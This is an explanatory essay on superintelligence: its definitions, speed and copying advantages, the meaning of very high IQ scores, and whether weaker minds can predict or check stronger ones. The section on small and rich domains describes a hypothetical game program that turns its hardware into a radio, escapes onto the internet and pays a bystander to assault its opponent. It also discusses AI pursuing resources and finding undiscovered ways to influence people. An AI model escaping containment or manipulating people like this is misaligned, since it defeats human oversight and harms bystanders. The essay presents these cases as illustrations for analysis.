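# What a Mind Far More Intelligent Than Ours Could Accomplish, and Why It Is Hard to Estimate

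## What is meant by a mind far more intelligent than any human?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and many later writers use it or a similar one. Such a mind could be a machine, a person with a sufficiently altered brain, or a group of people and computers that work together tightly enough to count as a single thinker. Most current discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where progress has been fastest. AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, including some very hard ones, but no system yet does so in virtually all domains.

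### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

Whether one mind is more intelligent than another depends on what intelligence is. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts how the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and arrived at a single one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether an animal, a person or a program. The definition is based on what an agent achieves, regardless of whether it is conscious or how it works inside. The measure also depends on breadth, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster scores poorly because it can do nothing except play chess.

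Legg and Hutter gave the definition a mathematical form as well:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. There is no general way to calculate K, so nobody can work out the score of a real agent. The formula is useful mainly because it describes a continuum from the simplest reactive device to a theoretical optimum, in which the human level has no special place.

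Some researchers would include limits on time and other resources in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, considered this either superfluous or wrong. So under their informal definition, thinking faster makes an agent more intelligent only if it helps the agent achieve more.

A more serious dispute is over whether intelligence forms a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept much the same informal definition but argue that there are too many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. The formula above, which favors simple environments, uses one weighting among many. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, making errors that few people would make. Their objection is strongest when each of two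 minds is better in some areas. If one is better in nearly all areas, almost any weighting will rank it first, which is a good reason for Bostrom to require "virtually all domains".

Writers also disagree about whom the mind must surpass. MIT professor Max Tegmark gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a more measurable standard. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

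*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick altogether. It argues that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one by one would never end, and that a better measure is how quickly a system adapts to a new task. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported that an executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This usage is confusing because the statutory category it names includes quite ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations, and has nothing to do with Bostrom's sense.

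### How the idea developed

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was among the first to treat the matter as a problem of engineering. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the steam age. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, yet the workman has a thousand horsepower at hand, which is an amplification of ten thousand. An "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. (IQ is a score that places a person within the human population, with a mean of 100, and whether a score of a million means anything is another matter.)

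Ashby's argument is better than his number. He observed that any random source, left running long enough, will produce the answer to every question, along with a vast quantity of rubbish. Producing candidates is therefore easy, and intelligence consists in selecting the right one. Selection, unlike muscle power, is simple to amplify. Someone who picks one of two plumbers makes a choice of one bit. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits, so a small selection has led to a much larger one. A designer can likewise choose the machine that will do the choosing. Ashby had built a small example, the homeostat, which kept changing its own settings until its four needles came to rest at the centre. It drew on about 300,000 random combinations, and Ashby had not foreseen which of them would work. This is why the old objection that a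 machine can do no more than its maker fails.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to improve the person instead. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed improving people together with the physical artifacts, language and methods they work with, and the training they receive. The report pictures an architect at a screen three feet across, whose computerised "clerk" works out that one window will throw sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. With the same brain as before, the architect can solve problems that were previously out of reach. Engelbart thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited most people's effectiveness.

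The classic definition of a superhuman machine comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred a runaway process of improvement. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had wrongly guessed that such a machine would arrive in 1978.

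Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought these ideas to a wider public. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, intimate links between person and machine, and biology. Vinge called the routes that begin with people and their tools "Intelligence Amplification", and thought they were probably easier than building a mind from scratch. He estimated that by 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The term now refers more broadly to raising the intelligence of an existing mind through tools, biology or changes to its own design.

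Some routes are much faster than others. Biological enhancement by breeding, which Good considered a fallback in case machines reached a limit, has to wait for children to grow up. Better tools and organisation take effect sooner, but they still rely on the human brain, which limits their speed. AI has no such fixed component, so the largest claims about superintelligence are usually about AI.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

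Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms according to what makes it better than us, however it is created. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, like an AI software engineer that finishes a year's design work in an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts. Large companies and research fields are weak versions that already exist. A stronger one would be a million copies of one AI system, each reading a different part of the scientific literature and reporting to the rest. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, though it isn't necessarily faster at the tasks they can do. The closest comparison is between humans and dogs,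 since a dog could not understand a contract however long it had to read it.

Quality is the hardest of the three to imagine. We can picture speed by imagining a longer working day, and a collective by imagining a larger office, but we have no similar starting point for a faculty we lack. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and thought most speculation about superintelligence was implicitly about this weaker kind.

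With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can, one step at a time, so nothing a more intelligent machine works out is beyond people in principle. In practice, the quality of a mind's thinking matters as well as its speed, because someone must first find a good procedure to follow. Ashby gave the example of a problem with a thousand components, each of which has a hundred possible values. Testing every combination at one per second would take about 10^1993 years. A device that ran a million million times faster would still need about 10^1981 years, "practically no change at all". But if the components can be settled one by one, 100,000 tests are enough, which takes a little over a day at the original speed. A slow mind that notices this will finish long before a fast one that tests every combination. Not every problem can be divided this way, though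 Ashby thought that many real ones can, at least in part.

### The arithmetic of speed

Speed, at least, can be quantified. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare transistors with neurons in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would be a mortal danger to humanity. Transistors can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is ten million times faster than such a neuron.

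One switch of a transistor does less work than one spike of a neuron, so Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, performed one after another, to do the work of one spike. Dividing ten million by a thousand still leaves a 10,000-fold speed advantage. At that rate, a year of thought would take about 53 minutes, and a forty-year working life about a day and a half.

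The thousand operations that Yudkowsky and Soares allow cover only the signal that a spike passes on. They are not a prediction of what it would take to simulate a neuron fully, down to its chemistry, and they leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on the size of that computation, but they would be surprised if it required a chain of much more than a thousand steps.

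The figure also counts steps in sequence and doesn't measure how much hardware must work in parallel. Good recognized this difficulty in the 1960s. He wrote that computers would probably gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" because the human cortex has billions of neurons working at once. Good allowed that the brain may use much of its capacity to guard against its own unreliable parts, in which case a machine could manage with less. The 10,000 is therefore best taken as a rough indication of what existing hardware would permit if someone knew how to arrange it.

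The speedup also applies only to thinking, and much of what a mind wants to do involves waiting for the world. According to a review by Sandberg (2018), computation is still far from its physical speed limits, but communication and sensing have already reached theirs. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to circle the Earth, which would seem like 22 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope in part by being very small, or by living in a virtual world that kept pace with it.

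### Memory, copies and shared experience

A digital mind would have further advantages that require no new kind of thought. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. Storage alone is less impressive, since Good reckoned that a computer of the early 1960s could already hold ten million statements, the most anyone could learn in a lifetime. He admired human memory for its recall, the ability to bring up the right item at the right moment.

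Copying has no human counterpart. A surgeon trains for many years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. With software, an operator can duplicate a trained mind with everything it has learned, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and halt or restore them at will. The copies can also pool what they learn afterwards. People have to put their experience into words, whereas identical AI systems can directly exchange the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. Good anticipated this too in the 1962 essay, which said that machines in close enough communication could act as one, and that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions does not always teach what one would have learned by acting oneself.

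The gains from speed and copying multiply. The DeepMind bar is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, which for 20,000 experts is 200,000 person-years. One expert-level mind running 10,000 times faster than a human would need twenty years to do that much thinking, and twenty copies would need one year. This calculation makes two generous assumptions, that the work divides cleanly and that it never has to wait for an experiment. Even so, it suggests that a mind whose thinking is no better in quality than a good human expert's might come close to meeting a strict definition of superintelligence through speed and numbers alone.

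But human limitations may be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine with vast bandwidth might never need such abstractions, and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

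A superintelligence would still be subject to physical and mathematical limits, so it would not be omniscient or omnipotent. It is unclear what it could accomplish within those limits, or how far people can know the answer, since they have to reason about abilities they do not have.

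## Does an IQ of 300 or 1,000 mean anything?

Writers often give a superintelligence an IQ to convey how far it would exceed us. Ashby used a million, and more recent writers tend to use 300 or 1,000. Whether these numbers mean anything depends on how IQ scores are derived.

### Where IQ scores come from

To make an IQ test, psychologists give a set of problems to a large sample of people and rank them by performance. They then fit the ranks to a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84 percent of people is one standard deviation above the mean and scores 115. An IQ is therefore a rank and doesn't measure an amount of anything. A score of 200 isn't twice a score of 100, and a score of zero would mean only that the person ranked extremely low.

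Some older tests calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. The ratio makes little sense for adults, since a typical sixty-year-old does not outperform a typical thirty-year-old.

On the modern scale, every score implies a rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
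|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10^784 |

On the bell curve used for IQ scores, about one person alive today should score 195 or more, and the highest scorer among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be at about 200. The formula for the curve still produces numbers beyond that point, but they don't rank anyone. Even 160 is hard to measure, because a sample of several thousand people will include only a few who score above 145.

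Differences between high IQ scores still predict achievement about as far up as psychologists have been able to check. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus, 2014), by the physicist Stephen Hsu, describes a study that followed children who had tested in the top percent before the age of 13. The top fifth scored at a level reached by one person in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156. By middle age they were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to hold a patent, and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science or engineering.

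The scale also changes over time, because test-makers keep resetting the average to 100 as performance rises. On some tests, performance has risen by the equivalent of 30 points over the past century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. So an IQ has a definite meaning only for a particular population at a particular date.

### Adding up the genes

Hsu nevertheless predicted that genetic engineering could produce people with IQs above 1,000. His argument starts from the evidence that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. Suppose there are N places in the genome where a person can have either a helpful or a harmful version, and the effects add up. People then differ by chance in how many helpful versions they carry, with a standard deviation of roughly √N.

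*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) estimates that about 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence. On that estimate, having the helpful version at 100 more of these places than average would add one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu placed at perhaps six standard deviations above the mean, would have had about 600 more than average. Someone with the helpful version in all 10,000 places would be about 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points, above the mean.

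That figure is generous because it assumes that harmful versions are about as common as helpful ones. Hsu's data suggested that harmful versions are much rarer, with frequencies of 10 to 20 percent. In his example with a frequency of 10 percent, the average person carries 1,000 harmful versions, and one standard deviation is about 32 of them. Removing all 1,000 would raise IQ by about 32 standard deviations, to a little under 600. The estimate of N is also rough, because the signal Hsu was looking for was smaller than the noise in his sample.

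The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the effects add up. One variant can change or cancel the effect of another. Hsu acknowledged this and explained why such interactions hardly show up in the data. If two harmful variants are both rare, very few people carry both, so most of the differences between people come from variants acting separately. This is a good reason to expect the effects to add up among living people, but it is weak evidence about a genome unlike anyone's today. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and the prediction concerns someone with none. The relationship could be close to linear within that range and far from linear below it.

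Animal and plant breeding provides some evidence that it might stay fairly straight. After more than 100 generations of selection, the difference in oil content between high-oil and low-oil strains of maize is about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay almost one a day. But an egg takes about a day to form, so hens are now close to a limit that nobody could have found by comparing wild ones. And while breeders can measure the oil in a kernel directly, there is no test for an intelligence 32 standard deviations above the mean.

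*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a blog post, ridiculed the idea of turning every gene up to its maximum and added that no one knows what even an IQ of 100 means. That goes too far, since 100 is the middle of the population. But the complaint is fair for an IQ of 1,000, and Hsu himself thought it "not at all clear" that scores have any meaning in that range. He was confident only that such a person would be more able than anyone who has ever lived, a claim that doesn't depend on an IQ score.

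### Tying IQ to computing power

For AI there is another way to extend the scale, which is to tie IQ to effective compute. This is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The method borrows from item response theory, a newer approach to scoring tests in which every question has a difficulty and every person an ability, both in IQ points. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

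P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/s))

Here s describes how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and is typically 7 to 15 IQ points. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For the chance of success to rise from 10 to 90 percent, ability must rise by about 4.4 times s, or around 50 IQ points for an average question.

AI systems follow a similar curve on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. A benchmark typically goes from 10 to 90 percent solved over about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase corresponds to about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Intelligence on this scale grows with the logarithm of compute, so each gain of 50 points requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

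Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching 1,000 would take nearly two decades even at that pace, which would be hard to sustain. Chips can perhaps improve tenfold five more times before they reach a basic limit on heat. Better algorithms might supply another five tenfold gains, and the other eight would have to come from more hardware and energy.

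By this reasoning, AI systems in the early 2030s would have an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500. They would probably reach that level first in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and so easily produce new training material. In geology or urban planning, better training material often requires fieldwork or experiments.

The method at least gives high scores a meaning that doesn't depend on rarity. If two minds are 100 points apart and a task's difficulty is halfway between them, the formula predicts that the weaker mind will succeed about once in 80 attempts and the stronger will fail about once in 80. In a series of ten minds spaced 100 points apart, from an IQ of 100 to 1,000, each mind could reliably do some things that the one below it almost never could.

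But the rate of 50 points is shaky, because people who build benchmarks choose how hard to make them. They don't release a test that current systems already pass, and they often mix easy and hard questions so that the test stays useful for longer. If they aim for a test that lasts about a year, scores will take about a year to rise from 10 to 90 percent however fast AI is improving, and the width of the curve will mostly reflect their intentions. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives a similar warning about well-known graphs of AI progress. Their axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit, so the steepness of the line is uninformative. A better test of the exchange rate, which apparently nobody has done properly, would be to give the same unpublished questions to many people and to a series of AI systems, and compare the widths question by question.

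The estimate also fits differences between people poorly. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that human brains differ less than twofold in their number of neurons. At 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds only 15 points, yet many pairs of people differ by 60 or more. Most of that difference must come from something else, such as better wiring or better learning. One could count these as better algorithms, and so as more effective compute, but this would be circular, because a brain's effective compute would be inferred from the score it is meant to explain.

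Measured scores have also risen more slowly than the estimate implies. According to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July 2026 on an unpublished IQ test run by the project TrackingAI. The best scores on that test have risen about 15 to 20 points a year since early 2024, and at that pace they would reach 210 to 240 by mid-2031. A defender of the higher figure could plausibly argue that AI's total score climbs slowly even while its ability on each kind of puzzle climbs fast, because it finds some puzzles much easier than people do and others much harder. But if so, the total score is a poor guide to AI's ability.

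Progress could also speed up once AI does the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives one estimate of about six tenfold increases in effective compute in a single year. That would add 300 IQ points if all of it went into better thinking, though developers could instead use the gains to run more copies or run them faster.

### How wide is the human range?

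If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points, the range from 55 to 145, which includes nearly everyone, corresponds to a little under two tenfold increases. People have long disagreed about how large the gap between the least and most intelligent humans is.

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He put the village idiot and Einstein almost together. He argued that all human brains have the same parts, so the two people differ far less in design than either does from a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

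Yudkowsky's essay uses the diagram mainly to argue that a mind could be much more intelligent than Einstein. Many readers also inferred from it that an AI at the level of the village idiot would pass Einstein very soon afterwards, but AI progress so far is evidence against this.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collected cases in which machines had crossed the human range, and most took decades. Chess programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1300, the level of a weak club player, to the world champion's 2800. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Go took about 25 years. Later AI Impacts estimates, which run from beginner to superhuman play, are around 50 years for chess, over 30 for Go and, in AI Impacts (2020), over 30 for draughts. Image classification took only three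 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

Most of the slow cases are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledged. There is also a selection effect, because people only hold contests with machines when both sides have a chance, which leaves out tasks such as arithmetic.

More recent data cover a broader set of skills. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used technical and scientific benchmarks to place people and AI models on one scale. The best models passed the average person in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. If the trend continued, they would match the top human performers around October 2027. However, most of the human groups had only two to four results. AI has improved faster than this trend in competition mathematics, and AI systems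 achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *What AI scores while we can still keep score*.

Going from average to best in five years is much quicker than in chess, but far slower than the weeks or months some people once expected. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* discusses a reason the argument from similar brains fails. Every generation introduces new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will always vary in how many they carry. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it work much worse while leaving it almost identical in appearance. That similarity does not mean the working machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. The same point counts against Hsu's forecast. If the harmful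 gene variants are mostly small breakages, a person without any would have a human brain in perfect working order, and nobody knows how much better that brain would work.

It is still puzzling that AI should take years to get from the ability of one human brain to that of another so similar. Perhaps the brain evolved for other things, and most people can use only a little of its power for chess, while a few can use much more. That explanation works less well for driving, which relies on the vision and movement that the brain did evolve for, because self-driving cars also spent years between the worst and the best human drivers.

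Another possibility is that people are so far above other animals that even a modest loss of function spans a wide range of intelligence. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Or AI may be far above the human level in some component skills during those years and far below it in others, so that only its average happens to fall within the human range. This last account fits current AI systems best.

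Some of the disagreement is only about units. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a logarithmic scale, on which each class had ten times the impact of the next, and put Einstein half a class above Bohr and Heisenberg. On this scale, great physicists are enormously far above ordinary ones, though their brains are anatomically almost the same. We would predict the same discoveries whether we said that Einstein was slightly more intelligent than his colleagues and that slight differences in intelligence have an enormous effect on output in physics, or that he was vastly more intelligent and that output is proportional to intelligence.

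### Can one scale rank every mind?

IQ is useful for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise a good deal about a person. AI systems don't follow this pattern, as their IQ results show.

Jaš (2025) found that leading models had moved from around the human average to the top tenth of the population. By April 2026, two of them shared the top score of 145 on Mensa Norway's public IQ test, up from a best of 135 the year before. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), the test has 35 visual puzzles, which TrackingAI shows as images to models that can take them and describes in words to the rest. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times.

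A model's score depends heavily on how the puzzles are presented. In the results listed by Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 130 when given descriptions of the puzzles and 82 when given images. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 145 from images and 73 from descriptions. For a person, a score of 145 would fall in the top 0.2 percent of the population and a score of 73 in the bottom 4 percent.

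*What AI scores while we can still keep score* estimates how rare a person would have to be to match the machine, instead of using IQ tests. The perfect Olympiad scores correspond to a "Math IQ" of at least 177, a level that about 50 people in the United States reach. It is clear what this method measures, but it covers one subject at a time and stops working once no human can match the machine.

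Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI's high IQ score is weak evidence of general intelligence. They argue that solving IQ-style puzzles goes along with, at best, one type of ability in one species. They also argue that a bizarre error does not show that an AI is stupid. People fall for optical illusions that would look ridiculous to a mind immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

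Such errors persist in the newest systems. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly reworded. The top models still make mistakes on it.

Statistical evidence also supports the objection to a single scale. To get a sensible ranking of people and machines, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense or simple vision that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. When the researchers put these back, the average person ranked above the experts, partly because nobody had given the easy tests to experts. Filling in the missing scores with reasonable guesses restored most of the expected order, but the average person still ranked higher than seemed right.

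We can still compare some minds without a single scale. A mind that is better in nearly all areas ranks higher under almost any weighting of those areas. A stricter method, which mathematicians call a partial order, ranks one mind above another only if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. It leaves other pairs unranked, such as a chess program and a self-driving car.

A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would only come close to outranking us in this way, because "virtually all domains" allows for exceptions. The number of exceptions depends on how finely one divides the domains. Humans could still rank first if nearly all the weight went to the few things we did better, or if our lead in those things were enormous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect there to be some exceptions for as long as AI is built differently from us. A partial order also contains no distances, so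 it can't show whether the lead is 200 points or 900.

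## Can a less intelligent mind predict, check or understand a more intelligent one?

A chess player who keeps losing to the same opponent knows who is stronger without needing a scale of intelligence, but it is less obvious what else the player can know about the opponent. Predicting what a more intelligent mind will do, checking that its answer is right and understanding why it is right are separate abilities, and people often have one without the others.

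### Predicting the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position without a computer's help, you could make the same moves in your own games and play at least as well as Deep Blue. You don't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves. Neither could the people who built it, who were much weaker players than their machine. They could not have made it so strong while still knowing what it would do next.

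*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, extends this to every domain too complicated for perfect play. In such a domain, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. A commenter objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, but that person would be running the program rather than predicting its moves independently. Deep Blue also examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than a thousand years to work out a move that took Deep Blue three minutes.

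The argument depends on the word "always". A decent club player can foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, since some captures are obvious and some positions leave only one sensible reply. But someone who foresaw 39 moves out of 40 could still lose if the fortieth decided the game. A weaker mind may therefore predict a stronger one correctly most of the time, as long as some of its errors matter.

The principle takes its name from Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem as a writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. In a passage reprinted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vinge recalled that he once tried something similar and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

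The rule that characters cannot be much more intelligent than their authors is now called Vinge's Law. Authors can partly get around it. They can spend a week on a clever reply that the character makes at once, and a crime writer can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards. Authors can also report that a character won the match or cured the disease, but they can't supply the winning moves or the cure.

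In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

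The proof covers less than it seems to. A person who needed a year to work out what a machine would decide in a second could predict the decision accurately and still be far less capable. Bostrom's definition also allows for a few exceptions, where people might be able to predict a superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself argues only that we can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

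He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that our surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence. This seems wrong in many situations. In chess, for example, when one move wins and all the others lose, a grandmaster is much easier to predict than a beginner.

Computer science offers some further, rather indirect support for unpredictability. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. However, the theorem applies to very stupid programs as well as intelligent ones, and it doesn't stop us from predicting particular programs. Yampolskiy also mentions physicists who studied processes whose details nobody can learn without running them, and found that the large-scale behavior of some was still predictable.

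### Predicting the outcome

Deep Blue's builders didn't know its next move, but they knew it would try to win and would beat almost anyone. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which we can't predict a more intelligent agent's actions but are fairly sure of the outcome it will reach. As we grow more confident in a chess program's strength, we become less sure of its moves but more sure of the result.

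LessWrong illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If you have no idea, you can give each of White's 20 possible opening moves a probability of 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

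If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought was poor, the move is probably better than you thought, because Deep Blue chose it after comparing it with the alternatives. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably as bad as it looks. The probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves on any one turn don't show what you know about its goal and skill.

Predictions of this kind only work if we know the agent's goal, the agent is good at that kind of task, and the goal is achievable against whatever opposition there is. For example, nobody could have predicted the winner of a match between two copies of Deep Blue.

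Even when we don't know an intelligent agent's goal, we may be able to predict some of what it will do. If people found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were there to carry electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. Many different goals require energy and materials, so an intelligent agent will probably seek them whatever its goal. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that we can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid, and Bostrom, who was confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also suggested that people could use its creators' values to predict what it would turn the world into. This assumes that the creators manage to give it the values they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

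Knowing the outcome is also less reassuring outside chess, because it matters how the outcome is reached. Yampolskiy observes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have harmful side effects. If we knew only that a machine would eliminate a disease, we wouldn't know what it would do to people in the process. An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same difficulty, since it must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

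### Small domains and rich ones

Tic-tac-toe is an exception. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a child can learn to play it perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child, even if it chose unpredictably between equally good moves.

Most activities that matter to people, including chess, business, war and persuasion, are rich domains, meaning fields too large for anyone to list or bound the possible strategies in advance. An agent in a rich domain can be cognitively uncontainable, which means that people cannot think of every strategy it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that the agent doesn't have to be more intelligent than we are. A program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching options they rarely consider, and many anecdotes about odd behavior by AI systems are examples of this.

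A small domain may also be less closed than it looks, because a game-playing program runs on a physical computer. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the child's guaranteed draw depends on the program having no way to act except by marking squares.

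Uncontainability also has a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in plans that we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might well understand a scheme to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because nobody yet knew why it would work.

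We should expect more such plans in domains we understand less well. Those who expect many note that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, though their brains were the same as ours. They also think human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so there may be many undiscovered ways to influence people. Skeptics reply that some domains hold few surprises. For example, we know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Both sides seem right about their own examples, and most practical problems fall somewhere between them.

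### Checking the answer

Checking a result often takes much less ability than producing it. An 11th-century householder couldn't have told from a sketch whether an air conditioner would work, but could have felt the cold air from a working one.

Factoring is the standard example. Suppose you want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, gives 97. Checking this answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. A good mathematician might find the answer faster by noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). You don't need to know this trick to check the answer, and the multiplication is equally convincing whether the factors came from a mathematician, a machine or a lucky guess.

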